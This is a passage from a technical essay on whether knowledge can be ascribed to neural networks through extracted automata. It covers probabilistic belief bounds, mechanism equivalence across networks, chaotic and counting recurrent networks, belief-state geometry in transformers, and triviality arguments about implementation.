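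These methods check claims about time or about what agents can achieve, and their languages don't include the knowledge operator K. Adding K to neural interpreted systems should be straightforward in principle, since they already have local states. A pilot would know that the other aircraft is above if this is true in every reachable state with the same climb rate and advisory. But the check would have to cover every state that can occur at any time, unless the pilot's local state includes a clock. A five-second limit would leave out runs, so the check could wrongly conclude that the pilot knows something.

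### High probability in place of knowledge

Another remedy is to weaken the claim. We can ask how probable φ is when the network is in a given cell, rather than whether φ is true at every point in that cell. If this probability is at least 0.98, say, the network believes φ to degree 0.98. A few missing or misplaced runs then have only a limited effect.

To see how limited, suppose that φ is always true in the extracted model's version of a cell. Let m be the probability that the network is in the cell at a random moment, and let ε be the probability that the model has the wrong cell. If the network is in the cell and φ is false, the model must have the wrong cell, since otherwise φ would be true. Such moments therefore have a total probability of at most ε, so

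> the probability that φ is false, given that the network is in the cell, is at most ε/m.

If φ is sometimes false in the model's version of the cell too, and these moments have a total probability of v, the bound becomes (v + ε)/m. The table shows the degree of belief that the simpler bound guarantees:

| Probability that the model has the wrong cell | Cell holds 50% of moments | Cell holds 5% | Cell holds 0.5% |
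| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% | 80% |
| 0.005% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Knowledge verdicts are least reliable for rare cells, because even a very accurate model can be wrong throughout a cell that the network seldom enters. The bound also requires state fidelity, so high output fidelity is enough only if the outputs determine the cells.

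An analyst who can read the network's activations can estimate the probability without extracting an automaton. Suppose the analyst fixes the cell in advance, then draws n independent runs and picks one random moment in the cell from each. If φ is true at all n moments, then with 95% confidence it is false at no more than about 3/n of the moments in the cell. With 3,000 runs, the bound is 0.1%.

Some of the connection between knowledge and action still holds. If the current cell always determines whether an agent acts, and φ is true 98% of the times that it acts, then the agent's degree of belief in φ, averaged over those times, is exactly 98%. This is a probabilistic version of the knowledge of preconditions principle.

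High-probability belief also lacks other properties of knowledge. An agent can believe something false. If it believes each of 20 facts to degree 0.99, its degree of belief that all 20 hold may be as low as 0.8. Splitting a cell can also lower the degree of belief, as it can lower Pawlak's degree of membership. Belief depends on how often each run occurs, while K depends only on which runs are possible, so a belief that is well founded on ordinary inputs may fail completely if an attacker chooses the inputs. For a safety claim about an adversary, I would not accept high-probability belief as a substitute for K.

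Software for this weaker notion exists. *EPMC gets knowledge in multi-agent systems* describes a model checker for a logic of probability and knowledge, with exact and approximate algorithms. The checker takes a description of the agents as input, so someone would still have to extract that description from a trained network and account for the errors in it.

### Do two interpretations describe the same mechanism?

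Researchers may also want to know whether a verdict about one network also holds for another. Two extracted automata are easy to compare, since minimal automata with the same behaviour are identical up to the names of their states. If the automata are identical, and each disagrees with its own network on at most a fraction ε of inputs, then the two networks disagree on at most 2ε of inputs, a bound that applies only to their outputs.

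Two networks can pass the same check without being equivalent. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on a Tomita language and another on only part of that language. In random tests, both appeared to accept only strings in the full language. Mayr and colleagues then learned an automaton for the strings on which the networks disagreed and found that the second network rejected the empty string.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva compare networks' internal mechanisms without first describing them. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this for two networks, they make variants of each by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. The resulting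 score, called congruity, is close to 1 if a network is as similar to the other network as it is to its own variants, and 0 if its own variants are always more similar.

Sun and Toneva tested this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Congruity therefore showed differences between the transformers that could not be seen from their accuracy.

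They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. This matches earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits for the task. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters counted as equivalent, so Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could interpret the smaller model and apply the result to the larger one. Two of the Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, but the reason is unclear.

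Such a transfer would be safe for verdicts about knowledge if a reversible linear map turned one network's activations into the other's after every possible history. Two histories would then lead to the same activations in one network exactly when they do in the other, so if local states are exact activations, both networks would know the same facts. Congruity is much weaker evidence because it measures similarity only on a sample, which was 200 sentences in the comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia. A high score is a good reason to try the small model's cells on the large one, but the verdict can still change if even one history falls into a different cell there.

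## Networks without a natural finite set of states

The example network has an exact three-state description, but some networks have no exact finite description at all. This supports a serious objection to reading knowledge off extracted states:

1. K gives no verdict until someone says which of a network's states count as the same.
2. In some networks, no finite grouping of states is both closed and able to predict the outputs.
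3. Any finite grouping of such a network's states is therefore an approximation, and different approximations can disagree.
4. Nothing in the network favours one approximation over the others.
5. So what the network "knows" under a finite grouping is partly the observer's invention.

A more radical version of the objection, which applies to every network, holds that an observer who can draw the cells freely can make any system match any automaton.

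### Nearby states that drift apart

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, describes a network with three state units and no input. It outputs A if the first unit is negative and B otherwise. Kolen starts it from 1,000 states inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step the states are still close together, but by the seventh they lie on both sides of the output boundary. After 50 steps they have spread over the whole attractor, the region where the network's long-run behaviour takes place.

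Some networks are sensitive to initial conditions, one of the marks of chaos. However finely their state space is divided into cells, states that start in the same cell eventually end up in different cells, even with the same input. An automaton built from the cells therefore looks nondeterministic, even though the network is deterministic.

One of Kolen's smaller examples can be used to prove this. The rule x → 2x mod 1 doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Let the output be A below 1/2 and B otherwise (Kolen uses three regions). The outputs are then the binary digits of the starting number, with A for 0 and B for 1. The starting numbers 0.30 and 0.31 give the same first six outputs but differ on the seventh. Any two different numbers eventually give different outputs, so the behavioural quotient has a separate cell for every number, and no finite closed partition predicts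 the outputs.

K can still be applied here, but the result depends on the size of the cells. With the two halves as cells, the system knows its current output but not the next one, while with four quarters it knows both. Knowing the current output and the following k − 1 outputs requires 2ᵏ equal cells.

Kolen's other argument concerns a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes r if it is in the right half and l if it is in the left. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, whose lengths differ by at most one. Taken together, wheels of all speeds produce a context-free language, which an automaton with one stack can recognize but a finite automaton cannot. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce a context-sensitive language, which even an automaton with one stack cannot recognize. Kolen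 concludes that a dynamical system's equivalence to a finite automaton comes from the researcher's bias.

The wheel supports a narrower conclusion, because the unlimited run lengths come from the whole collection of wheels. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences with two regions and seven with three, and a finite automaton can recognize any finite set of sentences. But a single wheel can still lack a finite set of states if it turns by an irrational fraction of a circle between checks. Any two different positions then eventually fall on opposite sides of the boundary, so no finite closed grouping of positions predicts the observations, even though nearby positions stay close together.

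Kolen allows an exception for engineers who train a network only to obtain an automaton and then discard the network, since how the network worked may not matter to them. Omlin and Giles's extracted automata, which made fewer errors than the networks they came from, are useful in this way. The exception doesn't cover anyone who wants to say what the network knows.

### How often training produces such networks

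Kolen's examples show what is possible, but Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, tested what training produces. They trained networks with two state units on small sets of example strings for the seven Tomita languages. They then applied partition refinement to each network's states, starting from the cells "accept" and "reject". If the refinement stops, the resulting automaton is exact.

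On a computer the splitting always stops, because the analysis rounds the states to a grid. Blair and Pollack therefore compared the automata from a coarser and a finer grid. If the automaton is much larger on the finer grid, the network probably has no finite description.

| Training set | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Smallest automaton that fits the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
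| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, when first learned | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, when first learned | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Three of the seven networks still showed no finite description after 10,000 passes through the data. The fourth network gained one between two successive passes, while its weights moved a total distance of only 0.004. The fifth had a seven-state description although its activations formed no visible clusters, so a network without visible clusters can still have finite states. The networks were tiny and trained on very little data, so the proportions may differ for larger ones.

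An observer can reach some correct verdicts about a network without finding its "true" states, even if the network has no finite description. For example, an early approximation of the second network showed that it rejects every string ending in 1. The approximation was nondeterministic, but it kept every transition that the network could make, like the existential abstractions discussed earlier. An observer who sees this network accept a string therefore knows that the last symbol wasn't 1, unless the grid missed an exception.

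### Networks that count

A network can also go beyond finite states by storing a count as a distance. Suppose it must predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's. Each a could halve the distance between the network's state and some fixed point, and each b could double it. The distance returns to its original value when the number of b's equals the number of a's.

In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe trained networks with two state units that work in much the same way. In one of them, each a multiplies the state's distance from an attracting point by about 0.775. The first b moves the state close to a repelling point, and each further b multiplies its distance from that point by about 1.36. The two factors nearly cancel, and the last b moves the state across the boundary into the region where the network predicts an a. Networks with two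 or three units learned a harder version of the task, with n c's at the end, by counting down in one direction while counting up in another.

Networks trained on strings with n up to 11 often handled n = 12 and 13, and one reached 18. Another training method produced a network that worked up to n = 49. A finite automaton with 100 states could describe that network, but so could four directions with matching rates of shrinkage and growth. Wiles and colleagues prefer the second description because it explains why the networks can handle longer strings than they have seen, for which an automaton would need new states.

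In exact arithmetic, an ideal counter of this kind has one behavioural state for each count. This grouping is natural but infinite. The definition of K doesn't require finitely many local states, so the ideal counter knows how many a's it has read. A finite partition has to fit infinitely many counts into finitely many cells, so the analyst's choice of cells determines the limit of what the counter knows about the count. The objection is therefore much stronger against using *finite* states than against ascribing knowledge to such a network at all.

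### Beliefs as points in a continuous space

Transformers can have a continuous set of natural states for a different reason. For a hidden Markov model, the natural states of a predictor are belief states, each of which is a row of probabilities for the hidden states. If η is the current row and the symbol x arrives, the new row is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x and moving from one hidden state to another, and **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

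Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states. The possible belief states about the process form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional final vectors to the triangle closely reproduced this pattern, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

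Their other process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Suppose an observer knows that a new triple has just begun. Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the two resulting belief states give the same prediction for the next bit. But if the second bit is 1, the third is certain to be 1 if the first was 0, and 0 if the first was 1. A network that merges the two belief states therefore cannot predict the third bit.

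The transformer kept such distinctions. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The full pattern could be read only from the vectors of all layers together, so an analyst who took the final layer's vector as the local state could miss some of what the network stores.

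In this process, merging belief states destroys plain knowledge of the third bit. In other cases it changes only probabilities. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. No finite series of tosses rules out either coin, so an observer never knows which one it is, however fine or coarse the cells are. But the probability that it is the coin favoring heads is 90% after two heads and a tail, and 99.9% after three heads. If one cell contains all three-toss histories with more heads than tails, the probability given that cell is 97.2%. An observer who relies on the cell and bets only when at least 95% sure would therefore bet after two heads and a tail, even though the probability given that history is only 90%.

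This matters for analysts who replace K with high-probability belief because their extracted model is inexact. The change gives them some protection against rare errors but makes their verdicts more sensitive to the partition. However, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that nearby belief states give similar predictions, so merging only nearby ones does limited damage to verdicts about high-probability belief. The same merging can still overturn verdicts about knowledge.

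Shai and colleagues used three to five hidden states and did not test whether the transformers use the geometry to update their beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) and Riechers and colleagues (2025) also found belief geometry in trained networks. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) found it in transformers trained on more realistic text, written by a language model steered with a hidden variable. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the finding to large language models reading a prompt. The evidence is weaker for ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Levinson found 13 candidate structures in Gemma-2-9B, but only a few passed a test of whether the geometry predicts anything beyond its individual features. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

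### Can any system implement any automaton?

According to Shagrir's *Computation Implementation Cognition*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar.

The trick is to define each automaton state as a list of physical states. Suppose a rock passes through four different physical states, s₁ to s₄, while an automaton would go through A, B, A, B. If A means "s₁ or s₃" and B means "s₂ or s₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B.

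Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that this is not implementation, because the automaton also specifies what would happen after other inputs and from other states, and the system has to match those counterfactuals. A list of what the rock actually did does not show whether it would match them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports the rejoinder that an observer who can define states freely can match the counterfactual structure too.

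This can happen in the example network because its exact activation value determines its whole signal history, apart from zeros at the start. Any finite automaton that reads the same signals and stays in its start state until the first non-zero one can therefore be used to divide the activation values into cells. Each cell contains the values whose histories lead the automaton to a particular state. The cells are closed for every possible sequence of signals, because the automaton's current state and the next signal determine its next state.

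The network therefore "implements" a device that records whether the number of +1 signals is odd, and another that records whether it is divisible by seven. Intersecting the cells of either device with P, N and Z gives cells that also predict every output. So a grouping can be closed, predict the outputs and cover all counterfactual inputs without being natural.

Chalmers also requires more internal structure. His combinatorial state automata have states with several components, and the causal relations among a system's parts must match the relations among those components (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). The example network has only one unit, so it can't implement an automaton that stores the sign in one part and the parity in another. This requirement excludes many unwanted implementations, but only if the parts are fixed in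 advance. An alignment map, which re-encodes the activations before an intervention, can create new parts. If these maps are unrestricted, much of the triviality returns, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

The same problem arises when researchers read logical statements off a network. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, consider a network that settles into a single stable state. If an observer can assign any interpretation to that state, the network encodes every possible set of statements. They say the field still lacks a general criterion for which maps from states to interpretations are acceptable.

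In their earlier framework, *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (2022), Odense and d'Avila Garcez set one firm rule, which is that two network states must get the same interpretation if their visible units have the same values. In the network that stores parity in units a and b, this rules out a distinction based on b alone if b counts as hidden, but it rules out no distinctions in the example network if that network's only unit is visible. They also suggest, but do not require, that small changes in the state should mean small changes in the interpretation.

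With a fixed margin, such a requirement would exclude the parity cells of the example network. The state after a −1 and then six +1 signals is almost identical to the state after seven +1 signals, but the two belong to different parity cells. P, N and Z are far apart. The five-cell partition also meets the requirement if the margin is small enough, so the requirement doesn't settle whether the network knows r, the fact that it has just received a +1.

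### Rounding and limits on length

A network run on a real computer has an exact finite description, because the computer's precision is finite. But if every stored value is its own cell, the network again counts as knowing almost everything its stored state can reveal about its history. Wiles and colleagues point out that a four-gigabyte computer is strictly a finite automaton with 2 to the power 2³⁵ states, but is more usefully described as a Turing machine with limited memory.

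The states also depend on the number format. If a computer stores x with 50 binary digits, the rule x → 2x mod 1 removes one digit at each step, so every starting number reaches 0 within 50 steps. With 60 digits, it can take 60 steps. The automaton is exact for the program on that computer, but it depends as much on the format as on the rule.

Limiting the length of the input has a similar effect. The number of possible histories is then finite, so a finite number of states is enough, and a verdict that states the limit can be correct. However, the automaton may need more states whenever the limit rises, and it doesn't explain what the network will do on longer inputs. A limit also doesn't prevent triviality. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running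 a program.

### Limits on the map

Another reply is to allow only simple maps from activations to states. This rules out the parity cells of the example network, because the map would have to alternate between "odd" and "even" over infinitely many intervals. It also rules out the very complicated maps in the proof by Sutter and colleagues. But they found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and the older debate about probes never settled this either.

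A simple map can still give a false result. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a somewhat more flexible map, the subject's gender could appear to control whether a verb was singular or plural. But if the map is limited too strictly, it can miss real distinctions, since a network may store them in a non-linear form.

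Testing a map on new kinds of input is more informative than only restricting its form. In one experiment by Sutter and colleagues, a flexible map failed on test sentences with names absent from its training data. Such a test can expose a map that has memorized its examples, but a map that passes may still fail on other inputs. Geiger and colleagues also connect questions about implementation to generalization and prediction.

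### Cells that attract nearby states

The most convincing reply is to look for closed cells that the network itself keeps apart. Suppose an error of up to 0.1 disturbs the example network's activation after every step, and suppose P is widened to include all values from 0.5 upwards and N to include all values from −0.5 downwards. From anywhere in P, an input of −1 leads to at most −0.56 even after the error, an input of 0 leads to at least 0.66, and an input of +1 leads to at least 0.89. The same holds for N with the signs reversed. Once the network is in one of these cells, errors of this size never take it to the wrong one.

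The errors also reduce what the exact activation reveals. Most values that can follow a +1 can now also follow a 0, so the network usually doesn't know r even if its local state is the exact value. If every run begins with a non-zero signal, the network still knows p, that the last non-zero signal was +1, whenever p is true. The noise now mostly determines whether the network knows these two facts, which previously depended on the analyst's choice of cells.

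The condition on the first signal is necessary because Z does not attract nearby states, so a run that begins with enough zeros could drift into P before any +1 arrives. If such runs were included, the network would no longer know p anywhere in P.

This reply also does little to help with networks that count. Wiles and colleagues cite proofs that recurrent networks can't robustly process non-regular languages when there is noise. As the count grows, the distances that store it shrink until errors obscure them. For a given level of noise, the network can know the exact count only up to some limit, and that limit no longer depends on how the analyst draws the cells. But on digital hardware the only errors may be rounding errors, which are so small that the exact activations still reveal a great deal. An analyst who assumes larger errors has to explain why errors of that size are relevant to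 the network.
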